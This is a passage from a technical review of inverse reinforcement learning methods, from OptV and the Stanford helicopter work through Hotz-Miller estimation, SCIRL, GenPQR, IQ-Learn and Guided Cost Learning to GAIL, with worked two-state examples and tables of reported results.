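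In a pendulum-balancing problem on a 70 by 70 grid, OptV's policy had an average cost of 13.06, which matched the optimum. The game algorithm's policy averaged 57.21 and the projection algorithm's averaged 41.15. But the problem fitted OptV's assumptions exactly, while the other two algorithms had to use a limited set of actions. All three methods received exact transition probabilities, so the comparison does not measure how much data they need.

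Learning a separate value for each grid point worked poorly on 12,000 recorded transitions from a pendulum that had to swing like a metronome. Ten smooth functions recovered the values much better once the learner could adjust their positions and shapes. Adjusting them is not a convex problem, but the data provide good starting positions because a skilled controller spends most of its time in useful states.

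Levine and Koltun object that features for values are harder to design than features for rewards. A reward feature might record the distance to the car ahead, while a value feature has to summarise everything likely to follow and may stop being useful when the environment changes. In their robot-arm tests, OptV generalised poorly as the number of dimensions increased. Dvijotham and Todorov argue that other methods also need value or policy features if they solve the forward problem approximately. This is a fair point about planners that approximate values, but Levine and Koltun's method needs neither a global value function nor a global policy.

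### The Stanford helicopter

IRL was only a small part of Stanford's autonomous helicopter work, which accounts of IRL often cite as a success. In *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (2006), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues made the helicopter perform flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel, in which it circles fast with its nose or tail pointing towards the centre. They fitted a dynamics model to recorded flights, then computed a controller by repeatedly linearising the model around a trajectory and solving the resulting LQR problem.

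Their reward had 24 features, including squared errors in position and orientation, squared controls, and squared changes in the controls. They first tried to learn the weights with Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, but its intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. They instead followed the logic of IRL by hand, comparing the helicopter's flight with the pilot's and adjusting the weights for the features that differed most. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights in simulation. When the real helicopter then oscillated in a way the pilot's flips did not, they increased the penalty for changing the controls.

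The resulting tail-in funnels had a typical position error of 1.5 metres and a heading error of 15 degrees over twelve circuits. Expert pilots could maintain this accuracy for only one or two circuits.

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng moved further from IRL by learning the intended trajectory instead of a reward function. A pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and they usually kept the best five or so demonstrations. Simple averaging would not work, because the pilot flew at slightly different speeds each time and the average might be impossible to fly. Their algorithm treats each demonstration as a noisy version of one hidden trajectory, stretched or compressed in time. It alternates between aligning the demonstrations and estimating a trajectory consistent with them and with the helicopter's dynamics.

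The aligned demonstrations also improved the dynamics model. The basic model, fitted to 20 minutes of flight data, could mispredict vertical acceleration by up to 3g during aggressive manoeuvres. It left out the state of the surrounding air, which the helicopter disturbs. The researchers learned a separate correction for each part of a manoeuvre. This probably worked because the air behaved similarly each time the helicopter reached the same point.

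| Part of the system | 2006 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Target trajectory | Specified by the designers | Inferred from about five demonstrations |
| Dynamics | One model fitted to flight data | Basic model plus corrections for each part of the manoeuvre |
| Reward weights | Adjusted by hand after comparison with the pilot | Chosen by the designers to penalise departures from the target |
| Controller | Repeated LQR approximations | Similar approximations, with continual replanning |

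The 2010 system learned new manoeuvres in less than an hour and often flew better than the pilot. Abbeel and colleagues found that a wide range of reward functions worked, probably because the helicopter could fly something very close to the target trajectory. Recovering the pilot's exact trade-offs hardly mattered once that trajectory was accurate.

The main difficulty described in the 2006 helicopter paper was unsafe reward weights, not computing time. A policy that matches a pilot's average features in simulation can still crash a real helicopter. Dvijotham and Todorov instead cite the helicopter as a reason to be wary of methods that solve the forward problem repeatedly.

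### Human reaching

In *Direct Loss Minimization Inverse Optimal Control* (2015), Doerr, Ratliff and colleagues wrote that the most established applications of inverse optimal control were in low-dimensional problems, such as navigation, where exact planning is feasible. For humanoid robots, even providing good demonstrations can be difficult. They proposed searching directly for a reward whose planned movements resemble the demonstrations, and tested this method on reaching and grasping.

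Research on human movement still often uses simplified tasks. *Toward Global Intent Inference for Human Motion by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Mehrdad, Sabbah and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 15 people reaching for a bar from five starting postures, with 20 trials per posture. Only the shoulder and elbow could move, so the state had two angles and two velocities. The cost was a weighted sum of seven terms, including energy, joint acceleration and changes in torque. The weights could change during the movement, about every two recorded samples.

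Their algorithm keeps a list of the trajectories it has generated. It adjusts the weights to make the human movements more likely than those on the list, then plans a new trajectory with the new weights. It accepts the change only if the new trajectory is closer to the recorded movements in both joint angle and velocity. Otherwise it tries a smaller change.

With separate weights for each person and posture, the typical error in joint angles was 9.6 degrees. An earlier study of the same recordings, which kept the weights fixed throughout the movement, had an error of 15.4 degrees. Joint acceleration had the largest influence on the learned cost, especially near the start and end of the reach.

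Mehrdad and colleagues also report that a single cost for all people and postures reduced the error by more than 27%, but their results for the five postures average 12.5 degrees, a reduction of about 20%. The overall figure behind the 27% claim is identical to the result for one posture in the first experiment, so it looks like a copying error. Giving each person a separate cost across all postures produced almost the same average, 12.5 degrees, so differences between people seem to have mattered less here than differences between postures.

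The better fit does not establish that people minimise joint acceleration. A cost that can change every two samples can describe the timing of a movement in great detail, and several combinations of the seven terms might produce similar reaches. The earlier study also used a different fitting algorithm as well as a less flexible cost, so comparing the two can't show how much of the improvement came from letting the weights vary.

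## Estimating rewards without repeated planning

Dvijotham and Todorov recovered values from recorded transitions without solving a planning problem, but their method works only for a special class of control problems. Because their standard method was so slow, economists had already developed a similar shortcut in 1993 for ordinary MDPs with soft-optimal choices.

Rust's nested fixed point algorithm, from the 1980s, uses an outer search to vary the reward parameters and make the recorded choices more probable. For each trial reward, an inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation, usually by a soft version of policy iteration. With 1,000 states, 200 trial rewards and five rounds of policy iteration per reward, the algorithm solves 1,000 linear systems, each with 1,000 equations.

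In 2012, Su and Judd proposed dropping the inner loop by treating the values as extra unknowns and the Bellman equation as a constraint. They reported large gains in speed, but Rawat and Rust explain that the gains arose because the nested algorithm used for comparison relied on slow value iteration. When the inner loop uses policy iteration instead, the two approaches take roughly the same time.

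An observer can save more computation by estimating the demonstrator's policy directly from the recorded states and actions, since the inner loop would return that same policy at the correct reward. Evaluating a known policy is much easier than finding the best one, because the Bellman equation for a fixed policy contains no maximum and is linear.

### Hotz and Miller's estimator

Hotz and Miller's 1993 estimator is simplest when the reward is a weighted sum of known features, $w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. It has four steps:

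1. Estimate the demonstrator's policy $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ from how often they chose each action, and the dynamics from the recorded next states.
2. For each action in each state, compute the discounted feature totals that would follow if the demonstrator then kept to the estimated policy:

$$\mu(s,a) = \phi(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \hat\pi(a' \mid s')\,\mu(s',a')$$

3. Compute the expected benefit from future unseen payoff shocks in the same way:

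$$e(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \hat\pi(a' \mid s')\big[-\lambda\log\hat\pi(a' \mid s') + e(s',a')\big]$$

4. Choose the weights $w$ that make the recorded actions most probable when the probability of an action is proportional to $e^{(w\cdot\mu(s,a) + e(s,a))/\lambda}$.

The last step is an ordinary logistic regression, since $\mu$ and $e$ do not change as $w$ varies. Ten features require solving eleven linear systems. All eleven have the same matrix, so a computer needs to do the slow part of the calculation only once.

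In the two-state example, suppose the observer knows that the reward is $w$ for each step that starts in B and zero otherwise. The demonstrator heads for B with probability 0.62 from either state, so the expected discounted time in B is 1 higher when starting from B than from A. With a discount factor of 0.5, heading for B is worth $0.5w$ more than heading for A, since the future shocks are worth the same in both cases. The observed choices imply a difference of 0.5, so $w = 1$, the true value.

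For any $w$ other than the true weights, the probabilities in step 4 describe someone who chooses well under $w$ now but follows the observed policy afterwards. This is harmless because the two policies agree at the true weights. Errors in the first step matter more. If the demonstrator visited a state only once, the estimated probability of the action they took there is 1, and this error affects the feature totals of every state that leads to that state. The estimator is therefore less accurate than the nested algorithm on the same choices.

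Aguirregabiria and Mira reduced this loss in 2002 by repeating the procedure. Each round used the fitted weights to compute a new policy, evaluated that policy and fitted the weights again. If the estimates converge, they match the maximum-likelihood estimate from the nested algorithm, usually after fewer rounds of policy iteration.

Step 2 also requires the dynamics, including the effects of actions that the demonstrator seldom took. In 2025, Adusumilli and Eckardt removed the need for an explicit model by using temporal-difference learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to estimate the discounted totals directly from recorded transitions. Rawat and Rust report that this is less efficient than maximum likelihood when the analyst knows the correct form of the dynamics, but that it avoids the risk of choosing the wrong form. The records must still contain enough examples of each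 action.

### Reward learning as classification

Klein, Geist and colleagues (2012) arrived at much the same idea from machine learning in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning through Structured Classification*. Their algorithm, SCIRL, treats each recorded state as an input and the demonstrator's action as its correct label. An ordinary classifier would score actions using features of the current state, but SCIRL uses the scores $w \cdot \mu(s,a)$, where $\mu(s,a)$ is the same table of discounted feature totals as in Hotz and Miller's second step. Training the classifier to score the demonstrator's action highest produces the weights $w$, which are also the reward weights.

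The methods differ mainly in the behaviour they assume. Hotz and Miller assume a soft-optimal demonstrator, so their estimator uses choice frequencies and includes a term for future shocks. SCIRL assumes a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state. It can use any classifier with linear scores, and Klein and colleagues chose one that requires a margin between the demonstrator's action and the others, as in Maximum Margin Planning. The zero reward gives every action the same score, so it classifies no better than chance and training tends to avoid it.

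Klein and colleagues prove that the demonstrator is nearly optimal under the learned reward when the classifier makes few errors and the feature totals are accurate. Their bound on the demonstrator's loss is loose: at a discount factor of 0.9, a classification error of 1% allows a loss of 1.8 times the largest single-step reward, even with exact feature totals and the best possible coverage of states by the demonstrator. The bound also grows with a coefficient that measures how far other policies can move into states the demonstrator rarely visits, and it becomes infinite if they can reach states the demonstrator never visits. The result does not guarantee that planning with the learned reward will produce good behaviour under the true reward.

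The difficult part is estimating $\mu(s,a)$ for actions the demonstrator did not take, since a demonstrator who always takes the same action in a given state provides no examples of the others. An observer who knows the dynamics can calculate these feature totals, and one with a simulator can try the other actions and then follow the demonstrator's policy. When only the demonstrations are available, Klein and colleagues assume that any other action only delays the demonstrator's action by one step, so its feature totals are $\gamma$ times those of the demonstrator's action.

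Under this assumption, the gap between the two scores becomes $(1-\gamma)\,w\cdot\mu(s,a_E)$, where $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, so training the classifier only selects weights that give the recorded trajectories a high total reward. If each feature marks one type of situation, the learner rewards situations that the demonstrator entered often and gives zero to those they never entered, whether the demonstrator avoided them or had no opportunity to reach them.

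This was enough for the driving simulator in Klein and colleagues' experiment. The car travelled on a busy three-lane highway, and the true reward favoured speed and penalised collisions and leaving the road. The 729 features marked combinations of the car's position, its speed and the position of the nearest other car. They gave SCIRL between 9 and 400 recorded transitions, planned once with the resulting reward, and measured performance from states chosen uniformly at random.

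With about 100 transitions, SCIRL matched Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm, even though the projection algorithm used exact dynamics and feature expectations. Both came close to the demonstrator. An ordinary classifier with 400 transitions did worse than SCIRL with about ten. SCIRL was about 100 times faster than 70 rounds of the projection algorithm. These results support SCIRL in a setting where good driving mostly means staying in the situations the demonstrator was in.

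### Classification followed by regression

Neither method so far removes the ambiguity in the reward except by restricting it to a few features. GenPQR, the algorithm in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, allows a separate reward for every state and action, but requires the analyst to state an assumption that fixes one number per state. The analyst chooses reference probabilities $\rho(a \mid s)$ for the actions and specifies the average reward $g(s)$ under them:

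$$\sum_a \rho(a \mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s)$$

If $\rho$ puts all its probability on one action, this sets the reward for that action. With the temperature scaled to 1, the algorithm then works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to predict the demonstrator's action from the state, and take the logarithm of its probabilities, $\log\hat\pi(a \mid s)$.
2. Treat $\log\hat\pi(a \mid s) - g(s)$ as a reward and evaluate the reference policy $\rho$ under it, by solving

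$$Q(s,a) = \log\hat\pi(a \mid s) - g(s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\rho(a' \mid s')\,Q(s',a')$$

3. Subtract each state's average and add the specified one:

$$\hat r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_b \rho(b \mid s)\,Q(s,b) + g(s)$$

The second step does not need a model of the dynamics. The learner starts with $Q = 0$ and computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition, using the next state that actually occurred. It then fits a regression to predict these values from the state and action, uses the fitted function as the new $Q$, and repeats. The learner can use any classifier and any regression method.

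The procedure works because the log-policy reward explains the behaviour, and every other reward that explains it differs only by potential shaping. Only one shaping term satisfies the stated averages, and solving the linear equation gives that term. An analyst who prefers a different assumption can rerun the last two steps without estimating the policy again.

GenPQR requires that the demonstrator sometimes take the actions that the reference policy $\rho$ uses, and that the data cover the states that following $\rho$ would eventually reach. The demonstrator must also take every action with some positive probability. Because the logarithm of a probability near zero is very sensitive to error, the method works poorly for demonstrators who almost always choose the same action. In the experiments, the researchers kept all estimated probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99 before renormalising them.

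A simulation compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, an earlier method by Geng and colleagues (2020) that requires one reference action with a known reward. The environment had five continuous state variables, five actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Both methods used the same estimated policy, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

| Trajectories | Share of steps with the reference action | Squared error, DeepPQR | Squared error, GenPQR |
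|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16% | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 16% | 1.48 | 0.76 |
| 2,500 | 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |

DeepPQR estimates future values only from transitions in which the demonstrator took the reference action, while GenPQR's regressions use every transition. GenPQR's advantage is therefore largest when the reference action is rare. With 40 actions and 2,500 trajectories, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4 and GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

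GenPQR's accuracy also depended on the regression method. In a separate comparison with 1,000 trajectories, GenPQR had an error of 0.37 with a plain classifier and a neural network for the regressions. Replacing the network with boosted decision trees raised the error to 1.07, worse than DeepPQR's 0.79.

Another experiment combined two datasets from a problem with 20 actions. One recorded only states and actions, and the other only states and rewards. Together they determine the average reward in each state under the demonstrator's policy, which can serve as $g(s)$. With 5,000 trajectories of reward data, this approach had an error of 0.21, compared with 0.44 for GenPQR with a reference action. Using the true policy and true averages reduced the error to 0.10, so about half of the remaining error came from estimating the policy and averages.

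In all these experiments, the researchers built the simulator to satisfy the stated assumption, so the results measure how accurately GenPQR estimates a reward when the analyst has chosen the right assumption.

### The two-state example with a false assumption

Consider again the observer of the two-state example who assumes that staying earns nothing in either state. The demonstrator switches in A and stays in B with probability 0.62, and the temperature is 1. The reference action is "stay", so $g = 0$ and the equation for staying in A is $Q = -0.97 + 0.5Q$, which gives $Q = -1.95$. The corresponding value for staying in B is −0.95. Switching in A leads to B, so its value is −0.47 + 0.5 × (−0.95) = −0.95, and the same calculation gives −1.95 for switching in B. Subtracting the value of staying in each state gives the rewards:

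| State | Action | Log-probability | $Q$ | Recovered reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | −0.97 | −1.95 | 0 | 0 |
| A | switch | −0.47 | −0.95 | 1 | 0 |
| B | stay | −0.47 | −0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| B | switch | −0.97 | −1.95 | −1 | 1 |

This is the shaped reward that left the agent stuck in A. The assumption rules out any reward for staying in B, so the method has to represent the benefit of being there as a positive reward for entering B and a negative reward for leaving it. The distortion grows with the discount factor. If the demonstrator had the same true reward but a discount factor of 0.9, the method would return 9 for entering and −9 for leaving.

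More data would not reveal the mistake, because the calculation already uses the exact policy and dynamics. The observer needs different information. If separate records showed that the average reward was 0 in A and 1 in B, the same three steps would return the true reward.

Setting a reference reward to zero is therefore a claim about what the demonstrator wants, and some of these claims are easier to defend than others. Rawat and Rust describe a study of people reading serialised fiction in which the reference action is to stop reading for good. It is reasonable to assume that a reader who has left a series gets nothing more from it. It would be much harder to justify assuming that an untreated patient is equally well off in every state of health.

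### One function for both reward and policy

A soft-optimal demonstrator's action values $Q(s,a)$ determine both the policy and the reward. At a temperature of 1, the reward is

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}$$

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, use this to replace the search over rewards and policies with a search over $Q$ alone. Their method, inverse soft-Q learning, starts from the min-max form of maximum-entropy IRL and adds a penalty on the reward. With a penalty on its square, the objective is to maximise

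$$E_{\text{demo}}\big[r_Q(s,a) - \alpha\, r_Q(s,a)^2\big] - (1-\gamma)\,E\big[V(s_0)\big]$$

where the first average is over the demonstrator's discounted visits, $s_0$ is the starting state and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy for any $Q$ is already known, so there is no inner planning problem. For finite states and actions, Garg and colleagues prove that the objective is concave in $Q$.

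A little algebra shows where the reward comes from. Discounted values cancel along a trajectory, so $(1-\gamma)E[V(s_0)]$ equals the demonstrator's average of $V(s) - \gamma V(s')$. Substituting this into the objective leaves

$$E_{\text{demo}}\big[\log\pi_Q(a \mid s)\big] - \alpha\,E_{\text{demo}}\big[r_Q(s,a)^2\big]$$

The first term is the objective of behavioural cloning, and the dynamics affect only the penalty. Among the rewards that fit the behaviour, the penalty selects the one whose squared values on the demonstrated steps are smallest. It has the same role as the stated assumption in GenPQR, but it is harder to interpret as a claim about the demonstrator.

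We can calculate its effect in the two-state example, with a very light penalty and demonstrations that start in B 62% of the time. The selected reward is 0.4 higher for heading to B than for heading to A, and on average 0.2 higher in B than in A. The true differences are 0 and 1. After the swap, an agent planning with this reward would again stay in A.

IQ-Learn can learn from demonstrations alone or with new transitions collected from the environment. Garg and colleagues report that it imitates better than earlier methods on Atari games with a third as many environment steps, and that its learned rewards correlate highly with the true rewards on standard benchmarks. This does not show that the rewards transfer, since a shaped reward can also correlate with the true one. Zeng, Garcia and colleagues (2022) object in *Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees*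 that the estimated $Q$ depends on the original dynamics and does not exactly satisfy the soft Bellman equation. They argue that the reward calculated from it is therefore a poor basis for planning under different dynamics.

Another weakness of methods of this kind is that they leave $Q$ undetermined outside the demonstrated states and actions, a result that Rawat and Rust attribute to Kang and colleagues (2025). Kang and colleagues' alternative, GLADIUS, learns the action values and the expected value of the next state as separate functions, and penalises violations of the Bellman equation. Like GenPQR, it assumes that the reward for one action in each state is known, and its results depend on that assumption.

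### Updating the policy and the reward together

Zeng and colleagues keep an explicit reward but do not finish planning before changing it. Each round of their algorithm improves the policy once under the current reward, then samples one demonstrated trajectory and one trajectory from the new policy. It changes the reward parameters $\theta$ by a small multiple of

$$\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big|_{\text{demonstration}} - \sum_t \gamma^t \nabla_\theta r(s_t,a_t;\theta)\Big|_{\text{learner}}$$

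For a linear reward, this is the difference in feature totals from maximum-entropy IRL. The nested version computes the learner's totals from the best policy for the current reward, whereas the single-loop version uses a policy that is still being improved. The reward must therefore change slowly enough for the policy to keep up. Otherwise, the learner would change the reward to correct mistakes caused by incomplete policy optimization.

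Zeng and colleagues prove that the number of rounds needed to bring the gradient within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of zero grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, so a tolerance ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many rounds. With a linear reward and unlimited demonstrations, the likelihood is concave and the algorithm approaches the best fit, but with a nonlinear reward it may stop at a worse solution. *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization* (2025) extends the guarantees to rewards represented by sufficiently wide neural networks.

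The algorithm reduces the computation in each round, but it must still run the learner's policy in a simulator or a real environment every time. These runs provide data on what happens when the learner leaves the demonstrated states, which demonstrations alone cannot provide. The algorithm does not resolve the ambiguity in the reward. Zeng and colleagues suggest using a state-only reward for transfer, and report that their method outperformed earlier ones in simulated robot control, including when they transferred the reward to a changed environment.

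### Starting from demonstrated states

A learner that runs its own policy also has to find the rewarding states. Suppose a task has 20 choices between left and right, every sequence of choices leads to a different place, and only the demonstrator's sequence earns a reward at the end. There are about a million sequences, and a learner that starts from the beginning may have to try most of them. It would have to search again whenever the reward changed.

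*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2023) avoids the search by starting the learner in states that the demonstrator visited. In the example, the learner can start just before the last choice, try both options and keep the better one. It then starts one choice earlier and repeats the process back to the first choice, which takes 40 trials instead of up to a million. Swamy and colleagues prove that using the demonstrator's state distribution can give an exponential speed-up, and report much faster learning on continuous control tasks.

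The method requires full observability, because the records must contain everything needed to put the system back into a demonstrated state. A robot arm's joint angles are not enough if the demonstration also depended on its velocities. The learner must also be able to restore the state, which is easy in most simulators but, as *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out, impractical for many real robots. The demonstrations need to cover the states that a good policy visits. A learner that always starts from these states may get little practice at recovering from mistakes that the demonstrator never made.

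Two approaches from 2024 use the demonstrations to guide exploration without resets. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* adds the demonstrator's transitions to the learner's stored experience, so the learner can estimate the value of good states before it reaches them. It also uses the demonstrator's recorded next action when estimating those values, since the learner's own choice may still be poor. *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* assigns low values to actions that lead away from the demonstrated states, so the learner doesn't have to try every alternative to rule it out. Staying close to the demonstrator's actions keeps the learner near those states, but small differences accumulate. At a discount factor of 0.99, a 0.1% difference in actions can produce a difference of up to 10% in the states visited.

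## Neural reward functions and adversarial training

Maximum-entropy IRL depends on the normalising constant $Z$, which sums the exponentiated rewards of all possible trajectories. Dynamic programming can compute $Z$ exactly on a road network, and Levine and Koltun used derivatives to approximate it near each demonstration. Both methods need a model of the dynamics. A robot pushing a plate into a rack usually has no such model and learns what an action does only by trying it, so it has to estimate $Z$ from sampled trajectories.

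Replacing hand-chosen features with a neural network also removes the convexity of the earlier methods. Suppose a network computes one reward weight as the product of two parameters, and the best weight is 1. Parameters of (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both give the best fit, but the point halfway between them gives a weight of 0 and a worse fit. A convex loss can't rise between two minima, so this loss isn't convex. The min-max objective that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour analyse is still convex in the reward function, but it is generally not convex in the network's parameters, which training adjusts.

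### Guided Cost Learning

Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, train a neural cost function on a robot with unknown dynamics. In their model, a trajectory $\tau$ with total cost $c(\tau)$ has probability $e^{-c(\tau)}/Z$. They draw $M$ trajectories from a known distribution $q$ and estimate $Z$ by importance sampling:

$$Z \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\frac{e^{-c(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}$$

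Dividing by $q$ corrects for the sampler choosing some trajectories more often than others. Each update lowers the cost of the demonstrations and raises the cost of the samples, weighting each sample by its term in the sum. For a linear cost, the update uses the familiar difference between demonstrated and expected feature totals, estimating the expected totals from samples.

The estimate is unreliable if the sampler rarely produces good trajectories. In the small road network with routes of 10, 11 and 12 minutes, the fastest route accounts for two-thirds of $Z$. A sampler that takes this route 1% of the time has a 37% chance of missing it in 100 trips. If it does miss it, the estimate of $Z$ will be far too low.

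The ideal sampler would choose trajectories in proportion to $e^{-c(\tau)}$, but the learner doesn't know $c$ yet. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the sampler and the cost together:

1. Run the current controller on the robot and add the resulting trajectories to a pool.
2. Update the cost using the demonstrations and the pool. Because the pool contains trajectories from several controllers, $q$ is the average of their distributions.
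3. Fit a linear model of the dynamics around the latest trajectories, then use an LQR calculation to improve the controller under the new cost. The calculation includes a bonus for varied behaviour and limits how far the controller can change.

The learner also includes the demonstrations among the samples it uses to estimate $Z$. Otherwise, it could keep lowering the demonstrations' cost without increasing the estimate, and the objective would be unbounded.

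The networks in the simulated tests had about 3,000 to 16,000 parameters and at most 40 demonstrations to learn from, so many different costs could fit. Finn and colleagues add two penalties on how the cost $c_t$ changes during a trajectory:

$$\sum_t \big[(c_{t+1}-c_t)-(c_t-c_{t-1})\big]^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)\big]^2$$

The expression on the left penalises sudden changes in the rate at which the cost rises or falls. The one on the right applies only to demonstrations and penalises rises in cost of more than 1 per step, on the assumption that a demonstrator makes steady progress towards a goal, although Finn and colleagues describe it as encouraging a strict decrease. The smoothness penalty helped in all four simulated settings they tested, and without it the robot failed to insert a peg into a hole. The progress penalty helped in three of the four.

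### Placing dishes and pouring almonds

Finn and colleagues then tried the method on a PR2, a robot with seven joints in each arm. In one task it gently placed a plate in a chosen slot of a dish rack, and in the other it poured almonds from one cup into another. People demonstrated each task 20 to 30 times by guiding the arm by hand. A hand-designed cost function for the dish task made the robot move so aggressively that it cracked a plate.

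The comparison method, relative entropy IRL, also estimates $Z$ from samples but doesn't adapt the sampler. For the dish task, success meant putting the plate in the right slot unbroken. For pouring, the score was the percentage of 15 almonds that ended up in the target cup. The last column gives the results of training a new controller on the learned cost, which was held fixed.

| Task and type of cost | Relative entropy IRL | Controller learned with the cost | New controller trained on the fixed cost |
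|---|---|---|---|
| Dish, neural network | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pouring, neural network | 10% | 84.7% | 34% |
| Pouring, quadratic cost without learned features | 0% | 0% | not reported |

The method learned the dish task from 90 trials on the robot, far fewer than the simulated experiments described below. But the fall from 84.7% to 34% in pouring shows that a controller can succeed even when the learned cost function is poor. The sampler had concentrated on trajectories close to the current controller's, so the cost function was accurate only there. Finn and colleagues suggest keeping the controller and discarding the cost function on such tasks, which makes the method a form of imitation. They compared it with other IRL methods but not with behavioural cloning, so the percentages don't show how much learning a cost function contributed.

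For pouring, a separate network reduced the camera images to a few positions, which served as input to the cost function. Attempts to learn the cost function directly from pixels failed because too many cost functions fitted the demonstrations.

### Generative adversarial imitation learning

If the aim is only to imitate, a learner may not need to produce a reward at all. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reach this conclusion by asking what policy would result from running IRL with an unrestricted reward and then planning. Let $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ be the learner's occupancy of a state-action pair (its expected discounted visits) and $\rho_E(s,a)$ the demonstrator's. The min-max form of maximum-entropy IRL is then

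$$\min_r \max_\pi \Big\{\lambda H(\pi) + \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,\big[\rho_\pi(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big]\Big\}$$

Ho and Ermon prove that choosing the policy before the reward gives the same solution. If the learner visits some state-action pair more often than the demonstrator does, the minimisation can push the reward for that pair towards minus infinity, and the learner's score falls without limit. Pushing the reward towards plus infinity has the same effect for any pair the learner visits less often than the demonstrator. The score is therefore finite only if all the occupancies match, and the rewards are the Lagrange multipliers that enforce this constraint. Since occupancies determine the policy, the learner must copy the demonstrator exactly.

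Exact matching makes little sense with limited data, because it would forbid every action that happens to be missing from the recordings. Ho and Ermon add a penalty on the reward that turns the inner problem into classification. A neural network called the discriminator receives a state and an action and estimates the probability $D(s,a)$ that they came from the demonstrator. It is trained to maximise

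$$E_{\text{demo}}\big[\log D(s,a)\big] + E_{\text{learner}}\big[\log(1-D(s,a))\big]$$

In each round of generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the learner runs its policy, updates the discriminator to better separate its own actions from the demonstrator's, and updates the policy to collect more of the reward $-\log(1-D(s,a))$. Here $D(s,a)$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the state-action pair came from the demonstrator. (Ho and Ermon label the two classes the other way round.) Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) keeps each policy update small. With an ideal discriminator, this procedure minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the learner's and the demonstrator's occupancies, which is zero only when they match.

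The ideal discriminator is $D = \rho_E/(\rho_E+\rho_\pi)$. In the two-state example, suppose the soft-optimal demonstrator starts in B 62% of the time, and compare the reward when the learner still acts at random with the reward once it has matched the demonstrator:

| State | Action | Reward for a random learner | Reward after matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| A | switch | 0.73 | 0.69 |
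| B | stay | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| B | switch | 0.61 | 0.69 |

At first the rewards favour heading for B. Once the learner matches the demonstrator, the discriminator can't distinguish them, so $D$ is 0.5 everywhere and every action earns $\log 2 = 0.69$. An agent that planned with this reward in a new environment would be indifferent between all policies. Saving the discriminator earlier would not help, since its output describes how the learner still differs from the demonstrator, not what the demonstrator wants.

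The reward is also positive everywhere, so in tasks where an episode ends when the robot falls over, it favours staying upright even if the discriminator has learned nothing.

### GAIL and behavioural cloning in simulated locomotion

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. In several, a jointed body has to run, and in Reacher, an arm has to move its tip to a target. Each demonstration contained about 50 state-action pairs. Higher scores are better.

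| Task | Demonstrations | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| Half-cheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Walker | 11 | 5,947 | 6,850 | 6,717 |
| Walker | 25 | 1,599 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | 3,236 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 |
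| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 |

GAIL needed far fewer demonstrations than behavioural cloning on the running tasks. A cloned policy makes small errors that lead it into states missing from the demonstrations, where it makes larger errors. GAIL trains the policy in those states, so it learns to return to familiar ones. Cloning worked better on Reacher, perhaps because small errors in reaching do not accumulate as they do in running.

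The size of GAIL's advantage is uncertain. Cloning scored much worse on Walker with 25 demonstrations than with 11, which suggests that results vary heavily between training runs. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven trained policies on the simpler tasks but did not report doing so for the running tasks. They also held out 30% of the cloning data to decide when to stop training, which left less data for the training itself.

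The tests suited GAIL in several ways. The simulator recorded every action and the full state, which took up to 376 numbers for the humanoid. The demonstrations came from policies that TRPO had trained on the true reward, so they were consistent and nearly optimal. Running also gives quick feedback, because a bad step soon slows the body or makes it fall.

Most importantly, simulated trials are easy to run in large numbers. On the ant, GAIL learned from about 200 recorded state-action pairs in the smallest dataset but collected 25 million of its own. On the humanoid it collected 75 million, while behavioural cloning collected none. Ho and Ermon say that the amount GAIL collected is comparable to what TRPO needed to learn the task from the true reward. GAIL therefore saves the work of writing a reward but doesn't reduce the number of trials, and few real robots could run so many.

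### A discriminator that contains a reward

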